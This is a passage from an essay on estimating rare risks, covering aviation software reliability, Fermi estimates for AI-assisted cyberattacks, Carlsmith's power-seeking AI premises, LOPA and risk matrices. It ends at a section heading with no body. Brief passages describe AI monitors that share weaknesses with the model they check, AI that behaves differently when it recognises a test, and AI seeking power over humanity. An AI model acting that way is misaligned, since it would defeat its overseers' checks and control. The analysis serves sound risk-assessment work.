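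Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of the software and hope that they never fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would bring the joint rate down to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify this independence. Different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often both versions fail together would require the same impossibly long test.

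Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability that the software will run for another *t* hours without one is:

$$P=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

A year without failures therefore gives only a 50% chance of another year without failures. To be 99% sure that software will get through a fleet's 60 million hours, the tester would first need about 6 billion failure-free hours. A tester who was already confident in the software would need fewer hours, but the final confidence would then come mostly from the earlier belief and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that evidence from good development practices, similar products and mathematical proofs could justify somewhat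 stronger claims, but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

These arguments limit what anyone can demonstrate. The software might still have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and many aircraft have flown safely with software that nobody could have tested to that level. But an assessor who puts a new system in the 10⁻⁹ band has to rely on something other than testing.

### What carries over to AI

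Aviation statistics come from large fleets of similar aircraft used in similar ways. Some AI systems accumulate operating data even faster. A service that performs a billion tasks a day could complete three billion without a failure in three days, which would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a billion tasks. This would be useful evidence about ordinary faults that users notice and report, but little evidence about harms that take months to appear or about tasks that nobody has yet given the system.

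The FAA lets manufacturers use the service record of an older system, but for a potentially catastrophic failure in a complex system, they must rigorously establish that the two systems are similar in both design and use. They normally also need the older system's full design data. AI developers would struggle to meet this standard when a new model can do things its predecessor could not. Irving expects a shift once models pass human level, which would be a more extreme version of the same problem.

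The assumption of a stable design is also weaker for AI. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA requires it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Developers can retrain an AI model, change its instructions or give it access to new tools within days, and even a small change may affect its behaviour in unintended ways. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when testers cannot inspect how an AI component works, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown. After a change, it may be hard to tell which earlier test results still apply.

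Independence between safeguards is the most useful requirement to borrow, and probably the hardest to meet. An AI model that monitors another may share its weaknesses, especially if developers trained both on similar data. If each missed a dangerous action 1 time in 1,000, multiplying the two rates would give a joint failure rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. Under the FAA's rule, the pair would count as a single safeguard until the developer showed that the two were independent, and a design that depended on the pair to prevent a catastrophe would not be acceptable.

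Civil aviation's probability calculations also leave out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of an external event covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. An input that turns up by chance once in a billion times may hardly matter, but an attacker can search for it and use it every day. The same problem would arise with an AI system that could recognise a test and behave differently outside it. A good test record would then be poor evidence of how the system behaves in real use, no matter how many hours it covered.

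Military practice treats AI largely as a software problem. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) draws its AI advice mainly from the software section of the military's airworthiness handbook. This approach seems sensible for an AI component with a narrow job, since engineers can limit its control over the aircraft and add independent safeguards. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know what the model will control.

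When a new system lacks enough data, the FAA allows manufacturers to build in extra caution, collect evidence in service, and later use that evidence to relax some of the precautions. AI developers could do the same by first releasing a model to a few users with tight restrictions. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to large ones to be informative. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for many cyber and software faults, but neither is safe to assume for a loss of control over AI.

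## Estimating an AI risk to the nearest order of magnitude

Aviation engineers estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by multiplying failure rates that they can measure. An assessor of AI risk has few measured rates, but can split the risk into factors, make a rough guess at each one and multiply the guesses. This is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The aim is to get the right power of ten, which is usually enough to choose a tenfold band.

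### A worked example

Suppose an assessor wants to assign a risk band to a very costly AI-assisted cyberattack. The example and its numbers are invented.

The assessor first defines the event, the exposure unit and the period: at least one cyberattack, anywhere in the world, in one calendar year, that does over $1 billion of damage and would not have done so without AI. The last condition matters because many attackers may use AI for something, even if only to correct the grammar in an email, and "AI-assisted" alone would cover all of them.

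The assessor then splits the event into factors and estimates each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For each factor, the assessor looks for a base rate (how often something similar has happened before) or at least a bound. Incident reports might give base rates for the first two factors below, and insurers' records might give one for the third. There is no record for the fourth, but it can't exceed 100%.

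| Factor | Best guess | Rounded | Plausible range | Expected attacks a year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year on targets where $1 billion of damage is possible | 40 | 30 | 20 to 80 | 0.021 to 0.084 |
| Attackers take control of the target's systems, given an attempt | 12% | 10% | 6% to 24% | 0.021 to 0.084 |
| Damage passes $1 billion, given control | 2.5% | 3% | 0.25% to 25% | 0.0042 to 0.42 |
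| Damage would have stayed below $1 billion without AI, given that it passed | 35% | 30% | 20% to 60% | 0.024 to 0.072 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 40 × 0.12 × 0.025 × 0.35, or 0.042 attacks a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about the same, at 4.1%.

The rounded column uses powers and half-powers of ten, so the available values are roughly 1, 3 (√10, or about 3.16), 10, 30 and so on. On a logarithmic scale, anything between 1.8 and 5.6 rounds to 3. The assessor can multiply these values mentally by adding their exponents: 1.5 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.5, and 10^−1.5 is about 3%. But rounding can change each factor by up to 1.8 times, so rounding four factors in the same direction can change the result by up to ten times. An assessor who has finer guesses should multiply those and round only the result. The error can be larger still when the factors arrive already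 sorted into bands.

The last column shows how the result changes when one factor moves across its range and the others stay at their best guesses. The result stays between 1% and 10% for every factor except the third, how often a successful break-in becomes a billion-dollar loss, which can move it down to 0.4% or up to about 34%. The assessor should therefore assign the 1% to 10% band and note that the estimate depends mostly on the third factor. Spending an afternoon on insurers' claims data would improve the estimate more than counting attempts more accurately.

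It may also be possible to check part of the chain against past events, even when the whole chain can't be checked. The first three factors imply that billion-dollar attacks of any kind happen 0.12 times a year, or about once every eight years. If four had occurred in the past decade, at least one of those three guesses would probably be too low.

### How errors grow

Suppose each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so the errors add up too. If they are independent, some of them cancel, and the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors. If they all point the same way, nothing cancels:

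$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9 \qquad\qquad 3^{4} = 81$$

Even the factor of 9 makes it hard to name a single band, because it would take the 0.042 attacks a year down to 0.005 or up to 0.38, a range that touches three tenfold bands. To get the product right to within a factor of 3, the assessor would need each of the four guesses to be within a factor of about 1.7.

Full independence is also optimistic. An assessor who overrates hackers will probably overrate them at every step. If the correlation between each pair of errors (on the logarithmic scale) is ρ, the combined factor for *n* guesses is

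$$3^{\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}}$$

With four guesses and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 32.

Errors in a product are also lopsided. An estimate nine times too low misses far more expected attacks than an equally likely estimate nine times too high adds. If the factor of 9 marks a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 2.4 times the middle value, or 0.10 attacks a year instead of 0.042. Calculating expected damage requires the average, though the middle value may be better for describing what the world is probably like.

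Bates multiplies conditional probabilities that are uncertain over several orders of magnitude and gets a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but emphasizes instead that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Commenters disputed the use of a geometric mean, which averages estimates on a logarithmic scale and so gives less weight to high ones than an ordinary average does.

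### Steps that depend on each other

The correct rule for a chain of steps is

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B)$$

where the bar means "given". A common mistake is to use the plain probability of *B* instead of its probability once *A* has happened. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

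Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can underestimate the risk by more than two orders of magnitude. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and 10% of hacking groups are experts who succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other 90% succeed 2% of the time. Across all groups, each step has an average success rate of 9.8%, and raising that to the fourth power gives about 1 in 11,000. But an expert group completes all four steps 41% of the time, so the true rate across all groups is about 4.1%, over 400 times higher. The multiplication fails because a group that gets through the first step is probably an expert one, which raises its chance at the second step from 9.8% to about 66%.

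Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If a break-in sets off an alarm, the next step becomes harder, and an assessor who ignores this will overestimate the risk. Small early AI failures could similarly alert people and make the later steps toward a catastrophe harder.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power. Each premise covers the period to 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

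| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
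| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% |

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, which moved it into the next tenfold band. Raising the probability of the first premise would not have been enough to do this, since setting it to 100% brings the product to only about 8%.

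Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain like his can mislead. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the result too much. If ten steps each deserve 99%, the chain has a 90% chance of holding, but someone who gives each step only 90% would estimate 35%. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this family of errors the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

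As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent. He also points out that using few premises has the opposite danger, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also leaves out every route to the outcome in which a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing routes. The bound depends on his probabilities for the premises, which could be too high.

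### From bands to distributions

A more elaborate method came out in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
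3. Estimate all of these without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the yearly damage.

The first three steps are close to the Fermi procedure above. Each expert then goes beyond a band by giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer fits a curve to each set of answers. In each of many runs, it draws one value from each of a single expert's curves and calculates the damage. Someone who is pessimistic about several stages therefore stays pessimistic about all of them within a run, which preserves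 some of the correlation that a simple calculation would lose. The output can support a claim such as "a 20% chance of more than $1 billion of damage a year", which a single band can't.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For seven of the nine, they estimated a higher risk with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

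Nine human experts worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The researchers also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts and compared the answers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Gaps of roughly this size are expected when estimates are multiplied, because two factors that are each 70% lower make the product eleven times lower.

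The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. One expert put the risk with AI at a third of the risk without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. A test of the estimates without AI was more encouraging. The researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and those estimates could draw on past attacks, which isn't possible for estimates about future AI.

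Some of the problems with a simple product remain. Murray and colleagues do not model the likely link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Their calculation also makes no allowance for routes to success that they did not list. They expect it to understate the total when a few extreme attacks account for most of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately. These gaps can be harder to notice in a smooth curve than in a tenfold band, because the band looks as rough as the guesses behind it.

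### Splitting the question or asking it directly

Modellers can instead describe the AI system to experts and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts can then allow for things that a fixed chain of factors leaves out, such as defenders spending more on security after heavy losses. If experts agree on every factor but give very different totals, they must disagree about how the factors combine. Multiplying their factor estimates would hide that disagreement, because it uses the modeller's view of how the factors combine instead of theirs.

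Defenders of splitting reply that narrow questions are easier to think about and to check against evidence. Two experts asked about "AI-enabled cyber damage" may picture completely different attacks. Readers also can't tell from a single total which stage of an attack is best to block. Some older studies of expert judgment support splitting, although they did not involve AI.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an attack into smaller steps can introduce errors. An expert asked whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed. If the question lists particular ways in, it will miss some real ones. Experts may also imagine different methods for each step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that couldn't happen. The researchers therefore don't split a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not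 on how it succeeds.

This seems like the right rule, and it favours splitting an estimate into factors more for ordinary cybercrime than for catastrophes, where there is little data at any level. There doesn't seem to be a good comparison of direct and split estimates for AI risks. Until there is, assessors could ask for the total first and the factors afterwards. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product of the factors is 4%, the gap is a reason to look for missing routes or for steps they wrongly treated as independent.

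### Whether anyone knows the exponent

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. He put the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. In the table's caption, quoted in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers to treat the numbers as showing the right order of magnitude and warns that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

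Giving a risk to the nearest order of magnitude is nearly the same as giving it to within a factor of 3, as a commenter on the post explained, because rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by at most a factor of √10. But Ord didn't round everything that coarsely. He gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for a group of other human-made risks, which differ by less than his margin of error. For AI, a factor of 3 either way gives roughly 3% to 30%, which crosses a band edge.

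MichaelA thought the factor of 3 implied surprising confidence, and suspected that even after years of research people may not know the right order of magnitude. He also couldn't tell which event Ord was estimating. "Unaligned AI" might mean only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might include systems that obey a malicious owner. Skipping the first step of the procedure can introduce more error than all the later arithmetic.

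Ord has argued that a sceptic who says 1 in 100 is not so far from his own view, since modest evidence could move a person from one figure to the other and either would make AI a global priority. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that the size of the estimate matters more than this, because Ord's central thesis, that humanity is living through a short period of uniquely high risk, depends on the risks from AI and engineered pandemics being about as large as he says.

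The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject such estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because no validated method supports them. If they are right, the risk is unknown even to the nearest order of magnitude. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and well-tested models, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and whether it happens would depend on the choices of companies and governments as well as on physics.

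Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that analysts cannot even list the ways advanced AI might cause a disaster, and a probability loses much of its meaning when nobody knows all the possible events. Their remedy borrows from terrorism insurance, where American insurers already have to estimate their losses from invented attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write equally detailed AI catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. This would lengthen the list of known dangers, but the underwriters would still have no claims history for most of them.

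The Doom Debates podcast's *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) replies that Kapoor and Narayanan misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, where a probability is a degree of belief. That definition explains what "10%" means, but it doesn't give a government any reason to trust one person's 10% over another's 0.1%.

A better reply is that ignorance of the exponent doesn't make the risk small. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were low enough to ignore, and it has no basis for that either if the exponent is unknown. Carlsmith similarly argues that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when nobody writes down a forecast. He gives numbers mainly because they make disagreement easier to locate than a phrase such as "significant risk" does. Neither point depends on his 5% estimate being accurate.

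In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, lists accountability as one benefit, since people can track who predicts AI progress well. Tracking works for the early links in a chain. By 2070, or much sooner, everyone will know whether Carlsmith's first premise was true, and yearly cyber losses could show within a few years whether a model was off by a factor of ten. The later links are harder, because a forecaster with an excellent record on AI capabilities may have no special insight into whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human control.

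## Multiplying, adding and ranking banded risks

Assessors often have to combine or compare risks that others have already sorted into bands, without seeing the original estimates. Multiplying banded risks makes the result less precise, adding them usually does not, and ranking them sometimes places a smaller risk above a larger one.

### Likelihood scores and severity scores

Suppose a company scores likelihood from 1 (0.001% to 0.01%) to 5 (10% to 100%) and severity from 1 (1 to 10 deaths) to 5 (10,000 to 100,000 deaths). Each band spans a factor of ten, so each score is a rounded logarithm plus a constant, and the sum of the two scores tracks expected deaths. A risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has the same total, 6, as a risk that scores 3 for both. At the lower edges of their bands, both come to 0.1 expected deaths.

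Many organisations multiply the scores instead, which gives these two risks 5 and 9. Multiplying can also reverse the order. A risk that scores 2 and 3 gets a 6 and ranks above the risk that scores 1 and 5, even though it has only about a tenth of the expected deaths. The method favours risks in the middle of both scales and underrates those that are very unlikely and very severe, as many assessors would consider an AI catastrophe to be.

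Wolters Kluwer found the same mistake in safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The guidance's scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" risk is twice as large as an "improbable" and "major" one. The first risk is one step higher on both scales, so if each step were a tenfold increase, it would be a hundred times as large.

Some arithmetic on risk scores seems meaningful when each band spans the same ratio. For example, the car industry's ISO 26262 uses roughly logarithmic scales for severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the situation. Engineers add the three scores, and a total of 10 puts a component in the strictest safety class. Krisper argues that any arithmetic on scores is meaningless because they are only labels for ranks, like "high" and "low". This is right for scales with vague or uneven categories.

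Simple addition requires the same ratio between steps on every scale. If likelihood rises fivefold per step and severity tenfold, a likelihood step should count for only about 0.7 of a severity step, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7.

### Layers of protection

Chemical companies use a method called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. *LOPA*, an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as a simplified technique that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and considers one cause and one consequence at a time. Analysts start with how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed, which they do by adding exponents. A safeguard counts only if it would prevent the accident, doesn't depend on the other safeguards or on whatever started the problem, and can be audited.

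Here is an invented example for a petrol tank that could overflow during filling:

| Step | Frequency or probability | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks during filling | once in 10 years | −1 |
| The alarm fails, or the operator doesn't stop the flow | 1 in 10 | −1 |
| The automatic shut-off fails | 1 in 100 | −2 |
| The vapour ignites and kills someone | 1 in 10 | −1 |
| Fatal explosion | once in 100,000 years | −5 |

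If the company tolerates one fatal explosion per tank in 100,000 years, the tank just passes.

Now suppose the operator and the automatic system both stop the flow by closing the same valve, which jams 1 time in 200. The table implies that both safeguards fail together 1 time in 1,000, but a jammed valve defeats both, so they must fail together at least 1 time in 200. Allowing for this raises the estimated explosion frequency to about once in 18,000 years. A third safeguard that closes the same valve would appear to reduce the risk tenfold, but the frequency could never fall below once in 20,000 years.

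*Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* notes that assuming independence can be too optimistic for such systems, while giving a dependent safeguard no credit can be too pessimistic. This is true of the tank, where ignoring the alarm completely would give one explosion in 10,000 years, nearly twice the true frequency.

The damage is greater if the alarm reads from the gauge that stuck, because the alarm then cannot sound in this scenario and deserves no credit.

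Real analyses contain such errors. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel companies submitted to Britain's safety regulator after the explosion. Many did not show that their safeguards were independent, often because two safeguards seemed to share a level sensor or a controller. One company listed failure of the tank gauge as a cause of overflow, then counted the alarm that depended on the gauge as a safeguard. Some analysts counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be nearby and again to lower the estimated chance that anyone would die.

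The studies' inputs also varied widely, with estimates of the chance that spilled fuel would ignite ranging from 3% to 90%. Some of that spread may reflect differences between sites and fuels. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on an assumption. A later review, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011), describes an engineer who did not know where his company's figures for human error came from, only that the company had always used them.

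Casey concludes in *Limitations and misuse of LOPA* that the method is unsuitable when safeguards share a cause of failure. Analysts can instead use a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to an accident and counts a shared part only once. Casey also cites a warning in the chemical engineers' handbook that LOPA may be inappropriate for accidents with very severe consequences.

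Both warnings apply to AI safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and has another model check its answers, and each safeguard misses 1 dangerous request in 10. Under LOPA, the three together would count as a thousandfold reduction in risk. But if 2% of dangerous requests use a disguise that defeats all three, the reduction is at most fiftyfold.

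### How the range grows

The tank example treats each input as an exact power of ten. If the analyst has only bands, the uncertainty in each step carries over to the product. Suppose an attack needs three steps, each with a 1% to 10% chance of success given the earlier ones. The chance that all three succeed is then between

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1^3 = 10^{-3}$$

The result spans a thousandfold range, or three tenfold bands. Each further step adds another band, so a six-step chain would give a millionfold range.

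The extremes are unlikely if the steps' true values are independent of each other and spread evenly across their bands on a logarithmic scale. The product then falls in the middle band, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, two thirds of the time. If all three values are at the same point in their bands, perhaps because the assessor made the same mistake each time, the product falls there only one third of the time. This widening adds to any errors in the estimates before banding.

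Cautious analysts may use the upper edge of every band. Here that gives 1 in 1,000, about 32 times the logarithmic midpoint of the range. The caution compounds with each step, so a risk estimated in many steps can look worse than an equally large risk estimated in few. An analyst who has only the bands should keep both edges and report the full range.

### Adding up a register

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it has identified. Suppose one contains 100 separate risks, each with a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Adding the lower edges gives 1 in 10,000, and adding the upper edges gives 1 in 1,000. The total is two bands higher than any single risk, so it can be unacceptable even if every risk in the register is rated "remote".

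The sum of several risks' probabilities is the expected number of events. The chance that at least one happens cannot exceed this sum, whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent and the sum is small, that chance is almost equal to the sum. If they share a cause, the chance of at least one event is lower than if they were independent, but several are more likely to happen together.

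To estimate a total from bands, an assessor needs an average for each band. If probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between *a* and 10*a*, the average is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 10}\int_a^{10a} p\,\frac{dp}{p}=\frac{9a}{\ln 10}\approx 3.9a$$

The logarithmic midpoint of a tenfold band starting at *a* is √10 × *a*, or about 3.2*a*. The average is higher because values near the top of the band raise it more than values near the bottom lower it. Using the midpoint therefore makes a total about 19% too low, which rarely matters. The error is larger for wider bands. In the US military's thousandfold "remote" level, the average is about 4.6 times the midpoint.

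An invented register for an AI developer shows how the totals build up:

| Probability of each risk | Number of risks | Average probability | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.00039% | 0.039% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.0039% | 0.078% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.039% | 0.078% |
| Total | 122 | | 0.195% |

A developer that accepted any risk below 1 in 1,000 would approve all 122 risks, although they add up to about 1 in 500. The two largest contribute as much to the total as the next 20 combined.

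Totals can also be more precise than their parts. If the 100 smallest risks are spread independently across their band, their sum has about a 95% chance of being between roughly 0.034% and 0.044%. High and low values cancel in a long sum, whereas each extra factor in a product widens the range. Cancellation doesn't help if the assessor made the same mistake throughout, so if every risk belongs one band higher, the total is ten times too low.

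Assessors can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. Under the standard behind the Buncefield studies, companies can't claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Chambers and Pearson found analysts claiming lower rates for individual components. In their illustration, the sensor, the logic unit and the valve fail 3.5, 1.5 and 5 times per million hours. Each rate is below the limit, but they add up to exactly once in 100,000 hours. Someone could similarly split "AI-assisted cyberattack" into ten entries, one per industry, and each might drop a band although the total risk is the same.

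Anyone setting a tolerable limit therefore needs to state what it covers. One of the companies in the review by Chambers and colleagues used a limit of one in a million without making clear whether it applied to everything on the site that could kill a worker or to one hazard at one tank. If a worker faces 50 hazards, applying the limit to each hazard separately permits 50 times as much risk as applying it to all of them together.

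LOPA has the same weakness because it considers one cause at a time. Chambers later compared this approach with one that combines several causes of the same accident. The 2017 British standard provides a worksheet for combining causes. However, *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* warns that adding up the causes in a complex system sometimes gives an unrealistically high total.

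*Risk assessment at AGI companies* raises the related concern that routine decisions may look harmless individually while their risks add up. It suggests checklists so that staff can assess these decisions without sending each one to a central team. Checklists make individual decisions more consistent, but someone still has to track the total risk.

### Cox's criticisms of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories, with a risk level in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined how well these levels match the size of the risks when likelihood and severity are expressed in numbers.

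Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same level, and others get levels whose ranges overlap. The additive scale described above has this problem too, since a total of 6 can represent anything from 0.1 to 10 expected deaths.

A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Krisper gives an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the US military's safety standard, both could get the highest frequency rating. But an ounce counts as a negligible spill, so the first leak is a "medium" risk, while the second is "high" despite losing less than a fifth as much fuel. An analyst could avoid this particular reversal by rating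 the weekly total instead of each spill, but the matrix method does not require this.

Reversals are especially common when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. For example, a two-by-two matrix for a $1 billion project might divide both axes at 50%. A risk is "medium" if either its probability or the share of the project it would destroy is above 50%, and "low" if neither is. A 60% chance of losing 15% is medium, with an expected loss of $90 million. A 40% chance of losing 35% is low, with an expected loss of $140 million. If the probability and the share lost always add up to 75%, as they do here, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one.

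This pattern is extreme, but the management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that a mix of likely minor problems and unlikely major ones is quite common. AI risks probably have such a mix, ranging from wrong answers to catastrophes.

The ambiguous inputs that Cox criticises are harder to fix by redesigning the grid. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cost $3 million in nine cases out of ten and $3 billion in the tenth. The usual loss is in the $1–10 million band, the average is about $300 million, and the worst case is over $1 billion, so two careful assessors could place the same attack three bands apart. They could avoid this by entering the ordinary attack and the extreme one as separate risks, each with its own probability.

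Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested risk matrices from the oil industry. Tiny changes in the boundaries between categories can change the ranking of risks, according to Oil IT's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, which reports a talk by Bratvold. The three researchers also used a "lie factor", which measures how much a chart distorts the numbers behind it, and found distortion on at least one axis in every paper they analysed. Bratvold considers these flaws inherent to the technique.

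The problem with boundaries persists even on a well-designed logarithmic scale. In this invented example, the assessor adds likelihood and severity scores, first with band edges at powers of ten and then with edges at 3, 30, 300 and so on:

| Risk | Expected loss | Scores with edges at 1, 10, 100 | Scores with edges at 3, 30, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% chance of losing $120 million | $1.4 million | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
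| 8% chance of losing $80 million | $6.4 million | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

With the first set of band edges, the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher because both its values are just above an edge, while the larger risk's loss is just below one. Moving the edges reverses the ranking, although neither risk has changed.

### What a better matrix can do

Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes remove some of these limitations, especially when risks differ greatly in size. Logarithmic axes also make errors easier to predict. When a score adds two band numbers and each band spans a factor of ten, a risk that scores one point lower than another is actually larger about 1 time in 24. This assumes that the true values are spread evenly and independently within their bands on a logarithmic scale. A risk that scores two points lower can't be larger if the assessor chose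 the right bands. A user can therefore trust a gap of two or more points and check the original estimates when the gap is smaller.

Cox's own test for a matrix is less demanding than a perfect ranking. As Krisper explains, every risk in the highest level should be larger than every risk in the lowest, and a small change in an input should not move a risk directly between the two. Risks at the same level should also be roughly similar in size. With linear axes and three risk levels, only one arrangement of levels on a three-by-three or four-by-four grid meets these rules. Designers who choose colours by eye, or to make the grid look balanced, will often break them.

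Another improvement is to calibrate the cells, so that each one shows how much safer the system needs to be. In an example from Baybutt (2015), *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, the cell for an accident that could kill up to ten people and happen once in 1,000 years contains a 3, meaning that safeguards must reduce the frequency by three powers of ten. The cell for an accident that could kill up to 1,000 people at the same frequency contains a 5. Both reductions bring the upper limit on expected deaths to 0.00001 a year.

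Calibration gives the levels a meaning assessors can check, but Cox objects that a risk's category isn't enough to allocate resources effectively, because it leaves out what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. Spending $1 million to prevent $3 million of expected losses is better value than spending $10 million to prevent $12 million, even if the second risk is in a higher category.

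Other defenders of matrices make weaker claims about the ratings. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix can focus decision-makers on the highest priorities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends matrices to AI developers, partly because they help developers compare and prioritise risks. Krisper would rather replace them with calculations that use full ranges and probability distributions. Such calculations are better for deciding between two expensive safeguards, but applying them to hundreds of minor risks is a lot of work.

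Screening is the most defensible use, provided that the assessor works from the upper edges of the bands. On the scale at the start of this section, a developer could set aside every risk with a total of 5 or less, because none can exceed one expected death. Some of the risks it studies further will also turn out to be below one expected death, but this only wastes a little time. The developer should still add up the risks it sets aside, because a hundred risks with a total of 5 each would come to about 15 expected deaths, using the average for each band.

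## A published AI framework built on tenfold bands

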